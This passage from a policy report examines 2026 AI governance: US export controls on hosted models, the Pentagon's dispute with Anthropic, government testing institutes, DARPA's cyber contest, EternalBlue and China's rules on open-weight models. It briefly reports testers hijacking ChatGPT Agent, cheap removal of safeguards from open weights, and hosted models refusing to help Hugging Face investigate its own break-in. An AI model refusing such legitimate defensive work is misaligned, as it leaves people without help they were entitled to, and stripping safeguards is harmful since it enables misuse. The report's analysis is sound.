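The legal basis was new in two other ways. The Commerce Department had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It also treated use of the model over the internet as an export. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, it had said that using software remotely isn't an export if no code or technology changes hands. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it lacked that power. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

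The order affected other developers as well. On 26 June OpenAI announced that it would first give its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. *Fable's Return and Fallout* calls this preview government-mandated, while Mayer Brown says the company did it at the government's request. After the events of 12 June, a developer might see little difference between a request and an order.

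By October the administration had a framework for model releases but hadn't published it. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* that this left it unclear which models the framework covers and whether companies may still share models with foreign governments. The careful developer in Bostrom's example would benefit from a rule that delays every competitor equally, but an unpublished rule gives it little assurance that competitors are being delayed too.

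### The Pentagon and the company that refused

The government that issued the Fable 5 order thought Anthropic's restrictions were too weak. Four months earlier, another part of that government had punished the company for keeping restrictions that the Pentagon didn't want.

Anthropic wanted assurances that the armed forces wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused any such limits. In February 2026 it labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which barred the department and its partners from using the company's products.

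Anthropic challenged the designation in court, with mixed results. In August a federal court in California found that one version of the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a second version, which rested on a different law, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

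The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. An army has reason to worry about a supplier that could change how a system behaves during a war. But the same argument applies to any hosted model, because the company hosting it can change or withdraw it. That ability also makes hosting useful against misuse. A government that takes the argument seriously would run open-weight models on its own computers or build its own models, and no company could then object to how it used them.

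The episode is mixed evidence for people who fear surveillance by their own government. A private company refused, the public heard about it, and one court protected the company's right to speak. But the refusal denied the Pentagon only one supplier, and the Pentagon could buy from others. No public evidence shows that this dispute influenced the June order, but when a government gives few reasons for shutting down a product, a company that has recently defied it can't easily rule out a connection.

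### Testing without the power to stop a release

Government testing institutes work mostly by persuasion. Britain set up the first one in November 2023, building on a taskforce it had committed an initial £100 million to, and the United States announced its own the same month. Both have since put more emphasis on national security and changed their names, the British one to the AI Security Institute and the American one to CAISI.

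Neither institute has the legal power to inspect or block a model, so both rely on companies agreeing to give them access. The benefit is that companies show them things they would be unlikely to show a prosecutor. For example, OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two previously unknown weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer for its user. When an attacker combined them with a known attack technique, about half of attempts to take over the agent's computer succeeded. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses within one business day. British testers working with the company reported more than a dozen problems in its safeguards against biological misuse.

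This was much quicker than the June order, and no customer lost access. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because companies choose which weaknesses to publicise and prefer those they fixed promptly. OpenAI also wanted the repairs, whereas Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights despite what the two institutes had found about its safeguards.

Under the AI Act as passed, the European Union's AI Office can demand information about a general-purpose model, evaluate it and order changes. The developer can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. These enforcement powers were due to begin in August 2026, so there is little evidence yet of what they achieve.

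An institute without powers also depends on its own government's goodwill. If the unpublished American framework restricts sharing with foreign governments, Britain's institute could lose early access to the best hosted models, most of which are American.

### Public money and private teams

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge is probably the clearest government success in this field, and it involved no control over anyone's model. The contest, announced in August 2023, required teams to build AI systems that could find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI contributed access to their models, and the prizes totaled $29.5 million.

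Seven teams reached the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. The organisers had planted 70 flaws in real programs, and the teams' systems searched about 54 million lines of code. DARPA reported that together the systems found 54 of the planted flaws (77%) and repaired 43 (61%), up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal a year earlier. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, and supplied repairs for 11 of them. The average task cost about $152.

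Team Atlanta, a group of universities and Samsung researchers, won $4 million. Four of the seven systems became free to download on the day of the announcement, with the others to follow. Trail of Bits, the security company that came second, made a version that runs on an ordinary laptop, though it still sends its hardest questions to a hosted model.

Planted flaws are an imperfect test because the organisers chose the kinds of mistakes the systems would meet. The systems also found only eighteen genuine flaws, while Mythos Preview found thousands eight months later. But the contest paid for repairs as well as discovery, support that the maintainers of PHP later lacked. It let several teams try different methods, as Thierer wants, without leaving the work to a market where the volunteers who maintain free software can't pay for it. The public also got the tools, so nobody can now withdraw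 them from a hospital or a small company.

The contest didn't solve the last step, which is getting repairs onto neglected machines. DARPA set aside another $1.4 million to help teams integrate their systems into software that critical infrastructure uses, but this is a small sum for the number of organisations involved.

### EternalBlue

The National Security Agency (NSA), which does electronic spying for the United States, faced the same choice that Anthropic later faced with Mythos Preview. It had found a serious flaw in Microsoft Windows and built a tool called EternalBlue to exploit it. The tool let an attacker take control of a computer over a network without anyone clicking on anything. The agency used the flaw to gather intelligence for more than five years instead of telling Microsoft at once, as Ellen Nakashima and Craig Timberg reported in *The Washington Post* in May 2017.

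Former officials said that the intelligence was extremely valuable and that some staff had worried about what would happen if the tool, EternalBlue, got out. After learning that it had been stolen, the NSA warned Microsoft, which released a fix on 14 March 2017. A group called the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on 14 April. On 12 May somebody used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded payment. WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries within days. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea.

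WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 NHS trusts, according to Britain's National Audit Office. The health service cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. The following month Russian military hackers used EternalBlue in NotPetya, which was even more destructive.

Microsoft had released a fix 59 days before WannaCry struck, so the NSA wasn't the only one at fault. The infected health organisations were running Windows machines that nobody had updated or that Microsoft no longer supported. Still, if the NSA had reported the flaw when it found it, those organisations would have had years instead of weeks to protect themselves.

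A government that held the best hacking AI would have to decide thousands of times whether to report a flaw the AI found, which could protect the public, or keep it secret, which could help the country's spies. The US government has a formal process for making these decisions and published its rules in November 2017, but the meetings are secret. Anthropic has agreed to take part in a government clearinghouse for software flaws, which President Trump's executive order of 2 June set up. The clearinghouse could speed up repairs, but it would also hold a list of unrepaired flaws that any foreign intelligence service would want to steal.

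The NSA had the military security that Aschenbrenner recommends, but it still lost control of its hacking tool EternalBlue. This counts against his view that a government is the safest place for dangerous AI.

### How China directs its developers

China's government has much more power over its AI companies than the US government has over American ones, yet Chinese companies give away the strongest open-weight models in the world. This is partly deliberate policy. House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a report with the House's committee on the Chinese Communist Party, cites a directive from China's cabinet, the State Council, to build an open-source AI system with "international influence". Developers also get subsidised computing power and money from state investment funds.

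The Chinese government strictly regulates the output of AI models offered to its own citizens. Since 2023, companies offering AI services to the Chinese public have had to uphold "core socialist values", and services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment. *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, a technical standard from 2024, asks companies to keep at least 500 test questions that a model should refuse, on topics including incitement to overthrow the state, and to show that the model refuses at least 95% of them.

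These rules apply to services inside China, not to weights that people download abroad. The government therefore controlled political speech closely while its companies published models that could attack foreign networks. Outsiders can also undo the political training, using much the same techniques that remove safeguards. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to discuss subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre.

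Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks China's leadership wants both openness and control. In a speech on 17 July, President Xi Jinping called for open source and sharing, which some people took as a promise that open-weight releases would continue. But he also called for AI to be secure and controllable. Webster traces this pairing to a 2014 slogan of Xi's. A Chinese regulation on generative AI likewise puts equal emphasis on development and security.

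On 16 October the Chinese government proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its catalogue of controlled exports. According to the American research centre CSET, the catalogue bans the export of some technologies and restricts the export of a longer list. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), an article in the state-owned newspaper Global Times, reports that the ban would cover core technology for models trained on sensitive national data and for AI agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure.

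China's commerce ministry gave the danger of AI that writes malicious software as one reason for the export controls. But AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would exempt anything already public and foreigners who use a Chinese model through a website or app. Open-source exports would get simplified licensing.

That last exemption is the reverse of what the US government did in June, when it treated remote use of a hosted model as an export. The Chinese government proposes to control the transfer of the technology itself. Under such a rule, a Chinese company could most easily sell its best model abroad by keeping the weights in China. Its foreign customers would then depend on a service that the company or the Chinese government could shut off. Misuse would be easier to monitor, but the model would be useless to Gladstein's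 dissidents.

So far Beijing has mostly shown that it could restrict model releases. Reuters reported in July that officials had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 that month, and those of K3.1 Pro by early November, after the draft came out. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) takes the proposal as a sign that the government can stop the releases but isn't doing so now.

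### Could a state restrict open weights at all?

Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) asked in *Where the Weight Lies*, published in Lawfare in November, what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. They also asked how it would affect digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it relies on. The answers depend on where a government tries to intervene.

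A government could forbid its own developers to publish model weights. The US government took a step towards this in January 2025 with a rule that controlled exports of the most powerful models' weights but exempted those already published. In May 2025, it announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule. By early 2026, open-weight models had surpassed the capabilities the rule was meant to restrict, according to *The Open Weight Paradox*. An American ban would also leave Chinese developers free to publish.

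The US Constitution might also limit government control of model weights. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but wants any licensing system to include protections for speech regardless. One precedent is strong encryption software, which the US government treated in the 1990s as a weapon that people needed a licence to export. Supporters of one program, PGP, printed its source code as a book, which they could legally send abroad for others to scan. Several courts came to treat source code as speech, and the government gave up most of the controls in 2000. Weights may get less protection, because people can't read them as they read source code.

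Once a model is public, a government can still act against the websites that distribute it and the cloud companies that run it. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that criminals would find a banned model harder to get than people assume, because they would need a site such as Hugging Face or servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which US law can reach. It compares the ban to laws against guns and child abuse images, which reduce harm even though some people break them.

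That is plausible for the largest models, since few criminals own enough chips to run them, but much less so for small ones. In 2023 Meta gave its first Llama model only to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had put the weights on a file-sharing network, where anyone could copy them. Alibaba also runs a large Chinese site for sharing models, which a US court can't shut down. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) accepts that developers lose control once weights are public, and thinks export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

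A cloud company also has to recognise a banned model before it can refuse to run it. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that people can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into products without disclosing where it came from. Even legitimate use is hard to track. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, and Chinese models help it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash has approved 25 families of Chinese models. Neither company has paid a Chinese developer anything, so spending figures are a poor measure of how widely American companies use these models, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

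The committee's Republican chairman, Andrew Garbarino, and his colleague John Moolenaar fear that American companies will come to depend on China. They compare the models to telecoms equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, and Congress set up a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment. In *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, Sharma (2026) similarly argues that China gives the weights away to sell the products around them. The worry about dependence has some support, since DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months. But a company that already has the weights can keep running them if the supplier turns hostile, whereas Huawei's customers still needed Huawei for parts and updates.

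Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, counts 12 recommendations from the chairmen, including barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, listing the AI components in products, and building up American open-weight models. These measures would reduce dependence on Chinese models and perhaps keep hidden faults out of power stations, but they would do little about criminals, who aren't subject to purchasing rules. An American purchasing rule wouldn't have prevented the break-ins at several large South Korean banks in late September and early October, which the chairmen themselves describe. According to public reports, the attacker used a free Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

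A wider ban on open-weight models would also hurt defenders. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) opposes one because these models fill a gap that American companies leave. They did so when Hugging Face was investigating its own break-in and hosted models refused to help. Brookings' *Why Open Weight Models Are Crucial for American AI Leadership* adds that a ban would weaken the incentive to innovate and invite retaliation from other countries.

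A government can therefore make open-weight models harder to get, but it can't make them unavailable, and foreign intelligence services and skilled gangs would keep their copies. Restrictions might still prevent a good deal of harm, because opportunistic attackers had the largest effect on the results in Commey's model and are the most likely to give up when the weights disappear from the usual websites.

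Those copies are already powerful. In September an American developer reported that Z.AI's newest open-weight model could build complete software attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had five months earlier considered too dangerous for general release. The chairmen estimated that removing such a model's safeguards would cost a few thousand dollars.

Governments have more influence over unpublished models, particularly if the United States and China act together, since their companies make nearly all of the strongest ones. On 23 July, both countries and 19 other Asia-Pacific economies signed a statement supporting open-source AI with "strong security assurance", according to The News International's *US, China agree on open-source AI security at APEC* (2026). Around the same time, senior US officials accused Moonshot of copying American models on a large scale and threatened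 sanctions. In September, the two governments set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. Neither has agreed to stop its companies from publishing a dangerous model.
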